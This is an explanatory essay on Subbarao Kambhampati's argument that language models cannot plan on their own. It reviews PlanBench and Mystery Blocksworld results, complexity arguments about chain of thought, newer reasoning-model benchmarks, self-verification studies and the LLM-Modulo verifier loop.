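# Kambhampati's argument that language models cannot plan or reason on their own

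## What does Kambhampati mean when he says language models cannot plan?

Subbarao Kambhampati, a professor of computer science at Arizona State University and a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, argues that large language models (LLMs) cannot plan. An LLM is a neural network that learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. Planning, in the branch of artificial intelligence where Kambhampati has spent his career, means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a given situation to a goal.

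In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), an essay for the Annals of the New York Academy of Sciences, Kambhampati wrote that he had found no compelling reason to believe that LLMs reason or plan "as normally understood". *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, a position paper by Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) that appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning, states more bluntly that LLMs "cannot, by themselves, do planning or self-verification". In both, Kambhampati treats the models as useful. He thinks they contain a great deal of knowledge about planning and are good sources of suggestions for outside programs to check, but that they cannot assemble that knowledge into a plan that executes. His exact claim matters because models released since late 2024 solve many of the problems that his early papers reported as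 failures.

### Planning knowledge and executable plans

The usual test case is Blocksworld, in which a hand moves blocks one at a time. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), the Arizona State group's set of planning problems for language models, allows four actions: pick up a block from the table, put a block down on the table, stack a block on another, and unstack a block from another. Each action has preconditions (facts that must hold beforehand) and effects (facts it makes true or false). The hand must be empty before it takes a block, and it can take only a clear block, one with nothing on top. To stack A on B, the hand must be holding A, and B must be clear. Afterwards A is on B, the hand is empty, and B is no longer clear. Planning researchers write such rules, along with the start and the goal, in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) so that a program can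 check a plan.

Checking a plan is simple. Let a state *S* be the set of facts true at some moment. If the preconditions of action *a* hold in *S*, the action removes the facts it makes false, del(*a*), and adds the facts it makes true, add(*a*), so the new state is (*S* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*). By the standard definition, given in *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (Sarrof, Du and colleagues, 2026), a plan is valid if each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the final state satisfies the goal.

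Now suppose that C sits on A, that A and B stand on the table, and that the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Six actions do it:

1. Unstack C from A.
2. Put C down on the table.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B.

The goal has two parts, A on B and B on C, and a planner that finishes either part before starting the other has to undo it. If the planner starts with A on B, it moves C to the table and stacks A on B in four actions, but then the hand cannot pick up B to put it on C because A is on top. If it starts with B on C, the hand can place B at once, but C is still on A, so A is now at the bottom of the pile. The plan that works starts on the first part by moving C off A, then puts B on C, and then returns to the first part and puts A on B. Planning researchers call this case the Sussman anomaly, after Gerald Sussman, who described it in his doctoral research,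 and they call the general difficulty subgoal interaction.

Because of this difficulty, Kambhampati distinguishes the knowledge a planner needs from the work of assembling a plan. The knowledge includes which actions exist, what each requires and changes, and how people usually break a task down. Assembly means choosing and ordering actions so that none interferes with another. A model asked for a wedding plan will list sensible items such as a venue, invitations, a caterer and a seating chart, but the list doesn't state what each step requires, and nobody intends to follow it exactly. If the deposit for the band uses up the money for the hall, the couple will notice and fix the plan. When Kambhampati and colleagues reviewed papers that credited LLMs with planning, they found that many wrongly treated this kind of knowledge as executable plans. Others used tasks whose subgoals do not conflict,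 or relied on a person to correct the draft until it worked.

Their own tests somewhat support the distinction. When they relaxed the rules so that actions no longer interfered with one another, the models produced executable plans more often. In the three-block problem, if the rules ignored everything an action undoes, B could still be moved with A on top of it, so either order of subgoals would work. PlanBench also puts the rules of the domain in the prompt, so missing knowledge of what the actions do cannot explain a model's failure there.

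### Why he thinks so

Kambhampati calls LLMs "n-gram models on steroids". An n-gram model predicts the *n*th word from the *n* − 1 words before it, and he describes GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, as roughly a 3,001-gram model. His argument starts from this training. Planning normally takes search, which means trying out sequences and backing out of dead ends, and he sees nothing in training on next-token prediction that would teach a model to do this.

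That inference is weaker than it looks, because a network that outputs one token at a time can still prepare for later ones. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, examined the internals of Qwen-3, a family of open models, on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant", and to write "an" the model must already represent the later word. They count this as latent planning only if the representation causes the model both to produce the later word and to write a context that fits it. In the 14-billion-parameter model, features representing "accountant" fed into features that make "an" more likely. Setting such features to zero made the models worse at choosing "an", and multiplying the features by five in cases where the models had failed made the models better at it. In rhyming couplets, the models often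 represented a rhyme early, but even the large ones rarely used it to choose the words leading up to it.

"Plan" here means much less than it does for Kambhampati. The network chooses a word in advance, without preconditions, a goal state or subgoals that can block each other. A model could do this perfectly and still put A on B too soon. So the finding does not refute him, but it does show that a model trained to predict one token doesn't necessarily prepare only one.

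He also borrows the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between System 1 thinking, which is fast and automatic, and System 2 thinking, which is slow and deliberate. He says an LLM is like a giant external System 1, whereas planning is System 2 work. The analogy proves little by itself, but he explains it with a mechanism he calls approximate retrieval. Unlike a database, which returns the stored record, an LLM rebuilds a likely completion word by word, mixing pieces of what it has seen, so there is no guarantee it will reproduce even an answer it was trained on. Kambhampati attributes both the models' inventiveness and their fabrications to this process.

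Retrieval and planning can produce the same text. Kambhampati draws an analogy with the interview question about why manhole covers are round, which may have tested analytical skill the first time someone asked it but now mostly tests whether the candidate has practised on old interview questions. Similarly, nobody can tell from one of GPT-4's answers in PlanBench whether the model worked out the plan or recalled it. The task was to get an orange block onto a red one. GPT-4 unstacked everything onto the table and then built what the goal asked for, which is a valid plan but takes six actions where four would do. The plan follows a recipe that works on every Blocksworld problem, which is to put all the blocks on the table and then stack them in goal order. *Symmetry-Aware Transformer Training for Automated Planning* (2025) notes that this never takes more than twice the minimum number of steps.

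To distinguish planning from retrieval, his group renamed the actions and objects in the problems without changing the logic. GPT-4's accuracy collapsed, while such renaming does not affect ordinary planning programs. This is good evidence about GPT-4, but the essay goes further. It dismisses improvement from fine-tuning (additional training on solved planning problems) as converting planning into memory. If every gain from training counts as better retrieval, no score can count against the thesis. The thesis is testable only if success that persists with new names and larger problems can count as something other than retrieval.

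### The constant-time argument

One of his reasons takes the form of an impossibility proof. The position paper argues that a system that takes constant time to produce each token "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own". To produce a token, the model makes one pass through a fixed number of layers. The cost of the pass grows with the length of the text so far, but it does not depend on how hard the question is. But some yes/no questions have no limit on the work they may need. His example is whether a theorem follows from a set of first-order logical statements. That problem is semi-decidable, meaning that a search will eventually confirm a theorem that does follow but may run forever on one that does not. The model outputs "yes" or "no" after the same single pass in either case, so in general it cannot have worked out the answer.

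Complexity theory supports Kambhampati's claim when a model answers immediately. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) summarises earlier proofs that a transformer, the network design behind today's LLMs, can then solve only problems in a small class called TC⁰. These are roughly the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve. Under standard conjectures, they do not include deciding whether a path connects two points in a directed graph. A plan is such a path, from the starting state to a goal state.

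Even a single pass can do more with plans than guess. Sarrof and colleagues proved that transformers can learn from short plans to check longer ones, provided that every effect of an action changes the state. Blocksworld meets that condition, so a transformer can tell whether block B is clear by counting the actions that cleared it and the actions that covered it. Counting fails in domains where an action may re-assert a fact that already holds, and the proof shows cases where the learning should not carry over to longer plans. The guarantee assumes a formal model of training and applies only to checking a plan, which is easier than finding one.

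The more serious problem for the argument is that models do not have to answer at once. Every token a model writes becomes input to the next pass, so a model that writes more computes more. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this buys, for an input of length *n*:

| Intermediate tokens | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | At most problems that need memory of about log *n* |
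| About *n* | Everything a finite-state machine can recognise, and nothing that needs memory much beyond *n* |
| Polynomial in *n* | Exactly P, the problems an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time |

The key step in the proof is that a transformer can simulate *t* steps of a Turing machine with *t* intermediate tokens, using the text as working memory. The proof assumes an idealised form of attention and a slight change to the standard architecture. The tokens also have to carry information. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) replaced intermediate text with rows of dots and found that they helped on certain tasks, but even a polynomial number of dots leaves a transformer inside TC⁰.

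These results largely undercut the claim that planning is impossible for language models. Finding some plan for a Blocksworld problem takes polynomial time, so a transformer can in principle do it by writing enough tokens. Finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, so a transformer cannot do it in a polynomial number of tokens unless P equals NP. The Tower of Hanoi with *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is too many to write out in a polynomial number of tokens. The same limits apply to conventional planning programs.

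A proof that suitable weights exist does not show that training finds them, so Kambhampati still has grounds for doubt. Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026), in *Planning with Transformers*, tried to show that training can find them. They trained a small transformer from scratch and ran it in a loop with an external memory. On each pass, the model reads a single instruction, writes its results to the memory, and selects the next instruction. It solved over 99% of unseen Blocksworld problems. The model did not discover how to plan, because people had designed the procedure and spelled it out in the training examples. But it executed that procedure reliably on new problems, so "approximate retrieval" is a poor description of what it did.

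Kambhampati has two replies to the point about extra tokens. One, in a footnote to the position paper, is that relying on step-by-step prompts or training data is "essentially changing the nature of the original prompt/training". This is fair when a user writes a worked method into the prompt, since the user then supplies part of the solution. It is less convincing when a model writes out intermediate steps unasked, because the question is the same and only the model has changed. In that case, the reply in effect limits the claim to models without that training.

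The other reply is that a model's output can vary in length without its computation adapting to the problem. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) support this with maze experiments in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* In one, described in *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer of about 380 million parameters on 500,000 mazes, each with a record of a standard search algorithm, A\*, solving it. The number of operations A\* needs gives an exact measure of difficulty. The model found correct paths in 80% of new mazes of the kind it had trained on, but it solved only five of 100 grids with no walls, where it just had to walk to the goal. On some of the easiest grids, it kept writing until it hit its limit of 32,000 tokens. For one unfamiliar kind of maze, *Beyond Semantics* (2025) reports a correlation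 of 0.02 between output length and problem difficulty.

By contrast, *Critical Thinking* (2025) found that on tasks equivalent to running a finite-state machine, the reasoning length that works best rises strongly with the number of steps the machine has to take. This is compatible with the maze finding, which concerns the length a model actually produces rather than the length that helps most. The maze model was also small and had seen only one kind of maze. Even if length never tracked difficulty, that would only show that models waste tokens, because a model that always writes 10,000 tokens still has room for any problem that needs fewer.

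### What "on their own" excludes

The claim is about LLMs "by themselves", and that phrase can rule out quite different kinds of help.

"On their own" can mean that the model gets no help checking or correcting its answer. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues call this autonomous mode in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023). The model gets one prompt and gives one plan, which a program named VAL then scores. They distinguish this from set-ups where VAL's objections go back to the model, and from sessions where a person keeps prompting it. A person who knows the right answer can unintentionally steer the model towards it, much as the questioners of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, gave away the answers through their body language.

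"On their own" can also mean without tools. A model that translates a problem into PDDL and passes it to a planning program will return a correct plan, but the program does the search. Kambhampati and his co-authors make a related point about agents, systems in which a model calls outside services. They say that being able to trigger actions does not ensure that the actions together achieve the goal.

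The strictest reading of "on their own" also excludes outside help during training. Reasoning models, which learn to write many tokens before they answer, train on problems where an outside program, the verifier, marks the final answers right or wrong. Kambhampati and colleagues describe this as compiling the verifier's signal into the model's parameters. Such a model may therefore owe its skill to a verifier even if it answers without a checker or tools.

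In the 2024 position paper, Kambhampati claims that language models cannot plan in autonomous mode, meaning without outside help when they answer. Help during training does not exempt a model from this claim, since the paper's evidence includes a version of GPT-3 that was trained on 1,000 solved Blocksworld problems and still failed about four in five of the test problems. A model that learned with a verifier and now produces valid plans unaided is therefore evidence against the claim as he wrote it. He pressed the separate question of how much credit the verifier deserves only later.

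### What "cannot" can mean

Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reported that reasoning models broke down on scaled-up puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. Nathan Lambert replied the following week in *The rise of reasoning machines* (2025), published in his newsletter Interconnects. He pointed out that the models could not output enough tokens to write the Hanoi solutions, and he objected more generally that "individual failures cannot be a proof of absence". This objection also applies to Kambhampati's tests. A few hundred failed problems show what certain models did with certain prompts, and a later model may do better.

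"Cannot" could mean that the design of LLMs rules out planning. Only the constant-time argument could establish that, and it holds for models that answer immediately. More modestly, "cannot" could mean that nothing in an LLM guarantees a valid plan, which is true even of a model that is right 99 times in 100. Human planners can't guarantee valid plans either, so the lack of a guarantee is a poor reason to deny that something plans, but it is reason enough to want a checker where errors would be serious.

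Kambhampati mostly means that the models' right answers come from the wrong kind of process. He and Lambert disagree about what reasoning is. For Lambert, the evidence of reasoning is that the intermediate steps help solve real tasks, and he is content to say that people are pattern matchers too. Kambhampati agrees that shortcuts are useful but will not call them reasoning unless whoever uses them can establish from first principles that the hunch is correct. On this reading, failures are evidence for his claim when they are paired with successes. If a model solves a problem and then fails the same problem under new names, its first solution depended on the words. Lambert's maxim does not undermine that inference. But the inference holds only for the model tested, so someone has to repeat the comparison for each new model.

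## How well do language models do on planning tests?

### How PlanBench works

Kambhampati's evidence comes mainly from PlanBench, a benchmark in which a program marks every answer, so a plan gets no credit for merely looking plausible. Valmeekam and colleagues modelled its problems on those of the International Planning Competition, a contest for planning programs. A generator produces random starts and goals in the planning language PDDL, and templates turn them into English, one sentence for each fact. The prompt sets out the rules, usually gives one solved example, and ends with the new problem. The model writes its plan with one action per line. A parser turns each line back into PDDL, and the plan checker VAL tests the result. An answer counts as wrong if the parser cannot find a plan in it.

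The main set has 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. In a second domain, Logistics, trucks carry packages within cities and planes carry them between cities. PlanBench also includes easier tests, and GPT-4 did surprisingly badly on two of them. In one, it was given a list of legal actions and named the resulting state correctly only 32% of the time, so it often failed to follow a plan. In the other, the prompt included a solved example of the same problem, with the parts of the goal in a different order. GPT-4 could have copied the plan, but it got 23% of these problems wrong.

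In February 2023, the models that Valmeekam and colleagues tested produced correct plans about 3% of the time. GPT-4 came out the next month and raised the average to about 12%, but its results varied by domain. With one example in the prompt, it solved 34% of the Blocksworld problems, 14% of the Logistics problems and 4% of a disguised version of Blocksworld. Valmeekam and colleagues also gave 50 people one ordinary Blocksworld problem each, and 39 of them (78%) found a valid plan.

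### Mystery Blocksworld

The disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, keeps the rules and changes the words. Picking up a block becomes "attack", putting it down "succumb", stacking "overcome" and unstacking "feast". The facts get new names too. A clear block is a "province", a block on the table is a "planet", an empty hand is "harmony", holding a block is "pain", and a block that sits on another "craves" it. The three-block problem now starts with C craving A, and the goal is that A craves B and B craves C. The same six actions solve it:

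1. Feast C from A.
2. Succumb C.
3. Attack B.
4. Overcome B from C.
5. Attack A.
6. Overcome A from B.

The prompt also states the rules in these words. In the version printed in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026), an object can be attacked only if province and planet are true of it and harmony is true. After the attack, those three facts are false and pain is true. Renamed domains are older than language models. Drew McDermott introduced them into the planning competition in 1998 to check that the competing programs worked on any domain.

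With no solved example in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 210 of the 600 ordinary problems, one of the Mystery problems, and none when random strings replaced the names. A solver that works from the rules in the prompt doesn't need to know what "feast" means, so GPT-4's successes must have depended on the familiar words, which most likely let it draw on text about stacking blocks in its training data. Kambhampati's group therefore reads the drop as a sign of retrieval.

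The new names may also have lowered scores by making the problems harder to read. People would probably do worse at attacking provinces than at picking up blocks too, but the researchers tested them only on the ordinary version. A model that answers immediately has no chance to translate "feast" back into "unstack" before it starts on the plan. But reading difficulty does not seem to explain most of GPT-4's drop. When the researchers asked it to write out the state before and after each action, with an example to imitate, it still solved only 9% of the Mystery problems.

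### Worked examples in the prompt

In *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested whether GPT-4 could solve planning problems once it was shown a method. They used chain-of-thought prompting, in which the solved examples include the intermediate steps as well as the answer. Their prompts ranged from general to specific. The most general just adds "let's think step by step". A more specific one demonstrates the general Blocksworld recipe of putting every block on the table and rebuilding. A narrower prompt covers only problems where all the blocks start on the table and the goal is a single stack, so the model only has to read off the order. The examples in the prompts used two or three blocks, and the test problems had up to 20.

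GPT-4 solved 4% of 261 single-stack problems with no examples and 59% with a prompt written specifically for such problems. Accuracy fell quickly as the stacks grew taller than those in the examples, although the same method works for three blocks or 20. The paper concludes that the models matched patterns in the examples and did not learn the procedure.

The scores only partly fit that conclusion, because the general recipe was not always less useful than the narrow prompt. GPT-4 scored 51% with the general recipe, not far below its score with the narrow prompt. Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, did better with the general recipe (37%) than with the narrow prompt (24.5%).

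The failure to scale is harder to dismiss. In a parallel test on nested one-digit arithmetic, GPT-4-Turbo got all 118 possible single steps right but still failed on long expressions. Stechly and colleagues infer that accumulated errors on single steps cannot be the cause, though a step that is easy alone may be harder in the middle of a long expression. The models did extend one very simple procedure, which was tracking whether a coin is still heads up after a series of people flip it or leave it alone. GPT-4-Turbo learned this from short examples and stayed above 90% accuracy until the series reached 31 people.

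### The first reasoning models

OpenAI released the reasoning model o1-preview in September 2024, and DeepSeek released another, R1, in January 2025. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) tested o1-preview alongside older models, and *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* (Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam, 2025) added R1. All scores below are for the same 600 problems, with no solved example in the prompt.

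| Year of test | Model | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld | Cost per 100 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 35% | 0.2% | $1.80 |
| 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 59.3% | 0% | $1.70 |
| 2024 | o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% | $42.12 |
| 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | 97% | 42.6% | $2.07 |

o1-preview cost about 25 times as much as Claude 3 Opus, which Valmeekam and colleagues counted heavily against it. That objection aged fast, since R1 came close to the same scores for about the price of GPT-4.

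The Mystery wording had been public for more than a year by then, so o1 could have been trained on it. The group therefore made a new version with random strings as names. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), for example, the stacking action is called "j4gv801gnu2it0yj". o1-preview solved 37.3% of these problems. The drop from 52.8% with the Mystery wording doesn't measure leakage, because the new prompts were also in PDDL instead of English. Still, o1-preview solved over a third of the problems without relying on what the names suggest.

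The gains shrank on longer problems. The group wrote 110 problems with six to 20 blocks, whose shortest plans take 20 to 40 actions. The o1-preview model solved 24% of them, mostly those that needed fewer than 28 actions.

o1-preview also did badly when no plan existed. The researchers took 100 ordinary problems and added a demand that made the goal impossible. In the three-block problem, for example, they could also ask for C on A, which would require each block to sit on another in a circle. o1-preview recognised 27 of the 100 problems as unsolvable. For 54 it gave a full plan, which had to be wrong, and for the rest it returned an empty one. With random names, the share of false plans rose to 79%, and the model also declared 11.5% of the solvable problems impossible. Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam accept that o1 and R1 can solve nearly all ordinary Blocksworld problems, but say that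 solving some of the simplest Mystery problems is still far from the robustness that real applications need.

### New tasks for newer models

Old competition problems are a poor test of a model whose training data may include their solutions. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, 2025) tested nine models on 93 problems from competitions held between 2000 and 2014. The best two, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in thinking mode, each solved 63.4%, while Fast Downward, a standard planning program, solved all but two problems. Models without reasoning training did well on the elevator problems, and Goebel and Zips suspected that the training data covered that domain.

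*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 newly generated tasks, 45 in each of eight competition domains. These are much harder than PlanBench, with Blocksworld problems of up to 477 blocks. Each model got the rules and the task in PDDL, two solved examples from other domains, and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt at each task, without tools, and the validator VAL checked its plans. The models were compared with three leading planning programs, which had 30 minutes and eight gigabytes of memory per task.

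Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the researchers added in a 2026 revision, solved 245 tasks, and the best planning program, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234. GPT-5 solved 205 and DeepSeek R1 solved 157. Gemini's 11-task lead is too small to rank it above the planner, since each model had only one attempt per task. They also have different strengths. In a domain about making sandwiches for children with allergies, Gemini solved 44 tasks and the best planner solved 31, but in one about coordinating planetary rovers, Gemini solved 16 and the best planner solved 34.

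Replacing all the names with random strings hurt the newer models much less:

- GPT-4.1, which has no reasoning training, fell from 20 tasks to none.
- DeepSeek R1 fell from 157 to 93.
- GPT-5 fell from 205 to 152.
- Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 245 to 231.

Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote far more reasoning tokens on the renamed tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536. This supports the view that renaming makes a problem harder to read, and that a model can overcome most of this difficulty if it can write enough reasoning tokens.

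New names do not completely rule out retrieval, however. Gemini's reasoning text shows that it often recognised a disguised domain from its structure, for example by identifying rules about pushing things around a grid as the puzzle game Sokoban. Corrêa and colleagues found this in four of the eight domains, including Blocksworld, and never in the other four. Gemini solved seven fewer tasks overall in each group after the renaming, but it should have lost much more in the unrecognised domains if recognition were keeping the scores up. Recalling a familiar domain by name or structure therefore doesn't explain these results, though Gemini's general skill may still come from training on planning problems.

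The best models no longer show the failures that supported Kambhampati's argument in 2023. They solve small Blocksworld problems almost every time. Renaming reduces the number of problems the strongest model solves by a few percent, whereas it made GPT-4 fail on nearly all the problems it could otherwise solve. The best models also handle problems far larger than any example in the prompt. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then rebuilt the stacks. The 2024 models could not extend this method to taller stacks, even when given worked examples. Companies have released newer models since, so the best current models probably score at least this well.

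### Long plans and short ones

Gemini 3.1 Pro still failed on almost a third of the 360 tasks, and a valid plan may be needlessly long. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, studied plan length with an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro. They built Blocksworld problems in which each of *k* goal blocks sits in a separate tower and has to end up in a new one. If *d*(*b*) is the number of blocks on top of goal block *b*, the shortest plan has

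2 × (sum of *d*(*b*) over all goal blocks) + 2(*k* − 1)

actions. Every block in the way takes two actions to move to the table, and every goal block except the bottom one takes two actions to put in place.

Gemini solved about 58% of these problems, including some with more than 100 goal blocks, while a planning program called LAMA stopped solving them at around 25. In the paper's results, Gemini found a shortest plan for only 21% of the problems, although the abstract says the models tracked the optimum almost perfectly. When each tower held two goal blocks, so that clearing one could interfere with the other, Gemini found a shortest plan for only 10%, and valid plans were typically 25–35% longer than necessary.

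The comparison with LAMA is also less impressive than it looks, because LAMA had 60 seconds per problem, against 30 minutes in the study by Corrêa and colleagues. The towers with one goal block each are also independent of one another, so a short purpose-written program could clear them in turn. A stronger result is that Gemini still solved large problems when the researchers rewrote them as puzzles about links in a graph, with no mention of blocks or stacking. This changes the whole description, not only the names. In this form, Gemini began to fail at about 90 goal blocks and failed consistently beyond 150.

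Other tests show limits at much shorter plan lengths. In *SokoBench*, Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026) reduced Sokoban to a straight corridor where the player only has to push one box to the far end. They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-oss 120B, an open model from OpenAI, on 80 such maps with lengths from five to 100. Accuracy consistently declined once a solution needed more than about 25 moves. Yet in the tests by Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-5 found a valid elevator plan with 1,729 steps.

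The corridor tests counting, which is a likely reason for the contrast. Its map is a row of characters, mostly blank, and the model has to work out exactly how many moves fit, whereas PDDL gives every floor and passenger a name. Monti and colleagues suggest that small counting errors compound. A model with a 2% chance of error at each step would get 60% of 25-step corridors right but only 13% of 100-step ones. The researchers also capped the GPT models' output at 32,768 tokens and accepted only an exact match, so an answer one move off scored zero. Losing count is a weakness in a planner, but the corridor has no conflicting subgoals, which Kambhampati thinks language models cannot handle.

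Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, address his concern more directly. Using ACPBench-Hard, a set of 1,040 questions about planning problems, they found that two underlying abilities explained the pattern of right and wrong answers better than one. Operational reasoning covers which actions are legal now and what state they lead to. Structural enumeration covers which facts any plan could bring about and which facts must be true at some point in every plan. In the three-block problem, for example, the hand must hold B at some point in every plan.

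In their model, the chance of a right answer is the product of a probability for each ability:

*p* = σ(θ₁ − *b*₁) × σ(θ₂ − *b*₂)

θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's two abilities, *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the question's difficulty on each, and σ turns each difference between ability and difficulty into a probability between 0 and 1. The model's chance of answering correctly is the product of the two probabilities, so strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in the other. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the model answers correctly only 18% of the time. Larger models and longer reasoning improved operational reasoning but barely changed structural enumeration.

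This could help explain why o1-preview wrote plans for impossible goals, since recognising that no plan exists requires reasoning about everything that could be reached. But Huang and colleagues tested only open models with at most 27 billion parameters, so larger models may not share the weakness. A model can also find a valid plan without being able to list the facts that must be true at some point in every plan.

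### Planning programs are cheaper

Fast Downward solved every problem in PlanBench's ordinary, Mystery and random-string Blocksworld sets, taking about 0.12 seconds per problem on a personal computer. o1-preview averaged 40 seconds on ordinary problems and 83 seconds on Mystery ones. The newer models still need a lot of hardware. Corrêa and colleagues note that DeepSeek R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics-processor memory, while their planning programs used one ordinary processor core.

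The model's slowness and expense are good reasons to use a planning program whenever someone has already written the problem in PDDL, but they don't show that the model can't plan. The planning programs also ran out of time or memory on more than a third of the 360 new tasks. Any plan they return is sure to be valid, though, whereas Corrêa and colleagues needed VAL to separate Gemini's 245 correct plans from its failures.

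## Why pair a language model with an outside verifier, and does it work?

If a language model could tell its valid plans from its invalid ones, it would not need a program such as VAL to check them. In 2023 many researchers expected models to be able to do this, because checking an answer usually takes less computation than finding one. Kambhampati thought this argument did not apply to language models. He reasoned that if a model retrieves its answers, it does not benefit when a task requires less computation, so it should be no better at checking answers than at finding them.

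### GPT-4 as its own critic

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati tested GPT-4 on 100 problems from each of four domains in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024). The domains were the 24 game, graph colouring, Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld. In the 24 game, the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, the player colours the points of a network so that no two linked points match, using as few colours as possible.

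The researchers had GPT-4 propose an answer, then used a separate prompt to have it check that answer. If GPT-4 judged the answer wrong, they added its criticism and all the earlier attempts to the next prompt, for up to 15 rounds. For comparison, they replaced GPT-4 as the checker with a sound verifier, a program that never accepts a wrong solution.

| Domain | One answer | GPT-4 checks itself | Program names the first error | Program checks 25 fresh attempts, no feedback |
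|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 game | 5% | 3% | 38% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 14% |

Self-critique lowered the score in three domains, mainly because GPT-4 rejected correct answers and then replaced them with worse ones. In a separate count, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings. It judged 72% of all the colourings correctly, but most of them were wrong, so a checker that rejected everything would have scored 76%. Its written criticisms often referred to links that were not in the network.

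Blocksworld was the exception. GPT-4 rejected only 15% of the correct plans there, though it also accepted 19% of the wrong ones, and self-critique raised its score.

The researchers concluded that most of the benefit of an outside checker comes from generating many guesses and reliably picking out a correct one. In three domains, asking the same question 25 times did at least as well as 15 rounds of feedback. But the content of the feedback mattered in Blocksworld, where GPT-4 reached 60% accuracy when the checker reported only that a plan was wrong and 87% when it identified the first error.

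### Models that check better

GPT-4 may have failed partly because of how the researchers prompted it. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) gave more exact instructions to Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model without reasoning training. For each action in its plan, the model had to look up the preconditions, decide whether they held, and write out the resulting state. On PlanBench's 600 Blocksworld problems, accuracy rose from 49.8% to 89.3% when the model took a majority vote over five critiques. When VAL checked the plans instead, accuracy reached 91.5%.

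Most of the improvement from self-critique came from the instructions. On problems with up to seven blocks, self-critique raised accuracy from about 56% to 79.5%, but only to 57.5% when the researchers removed the rules of the domain and the instruction to verify each action. Approving a wrong plan remained the model's most common checking error.

Training can also improve self-checking. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, worked on mathematical proofs in ordinary language, which no program like VAL can check. Their model at first tended to declare its own proofs correct even when a separate checker easily found flaws. They trained a verifier on proofs that experts had scored 0, 0.5 or 1, and trained it further to report only flaws that really existed. The proof-writing model then had to grade its own work, and for a properly formatted answer it received

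reward = 0.76 × *s* + 0.24 × (1 − |*s*′ − *s*|) × *m*

Here *s* is the verifier's score for the proof, *s*′ is the model's own score, and *m* is the quality of its self-assessment. A model could earn 0.24 for a worthless proof if it rated the proof as worthless, but it earned nothing if it rated the proof as perfect. With a large search over candidate proofs, the finished model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human scored 90. When it did not fully solve a problem, it could usually identify the real gaps in its proof.

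In their 2024 position paper, Kambhampati and colleagues did allow for this. They saw no reason to trust a model's critiques unless its training included corrections, and they granted in a footnote that a model could learn to verify plans if guarantees weren't required. But they also stated flatly that LLMs cannot verify plans and so cannot improve by self-critique, and the newer results contradict that. The stronger argument for an outside verifier is now that a model's approval doesn't guarantee that a plan is correct, however often the model is right.

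### How LLM-Modulo works

Kambhampati's proposed remedy is LLM-Modulo, a loop in which a language model makes suggestions and outside critics decide whether to accept them. It runs as follows:

1. A user specifies the problem, and the model may help fill in missing details.
2. The model proposes a candidate plan.
3. Reformulators, which can themselves be language models, translate the plan into the format that each critic needs.
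4. Hard critics test whether the plan is correct, for example whether each action is possible and the total stays within budget. Soft critics judge style and preferences, and these too can be language models.
5. If the plan fails, a controller pools the objections into a single message, the back-prompt, and the model tries again.
6. When every hard critic accepts a plan, the system returns it. If the loop reaches its limit on rounds first, there is no answer.

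In the three-block problem, C starts on A and the goal is A on B on C. Suppose the model moves C to the table, stacks A on B, and then tries to pick up B. VAL, the only critic here, executes the first four actions and stops at the fifth, reporting that B is not clear. The controller sends the problem, the failed plan and the error back to the model, which might now put B on C before moving A.

The model might also patch its first plan by taking A off B, putting B on C, and then putting A back. That plan takes ten actions when six would be enough, but VAL would accept it because it is valid. If plans must be short, the system also needs a critic that checks length. Newer models also produce plans that are longer than necessary. Cheng and Ling (2026), in *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*, asked models for complete solutions to 4 × 4 sliding-tile puzzles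 without tools or feedback. They found that even models that solved every puzzle wasted more moves as the required solutions grew longer.

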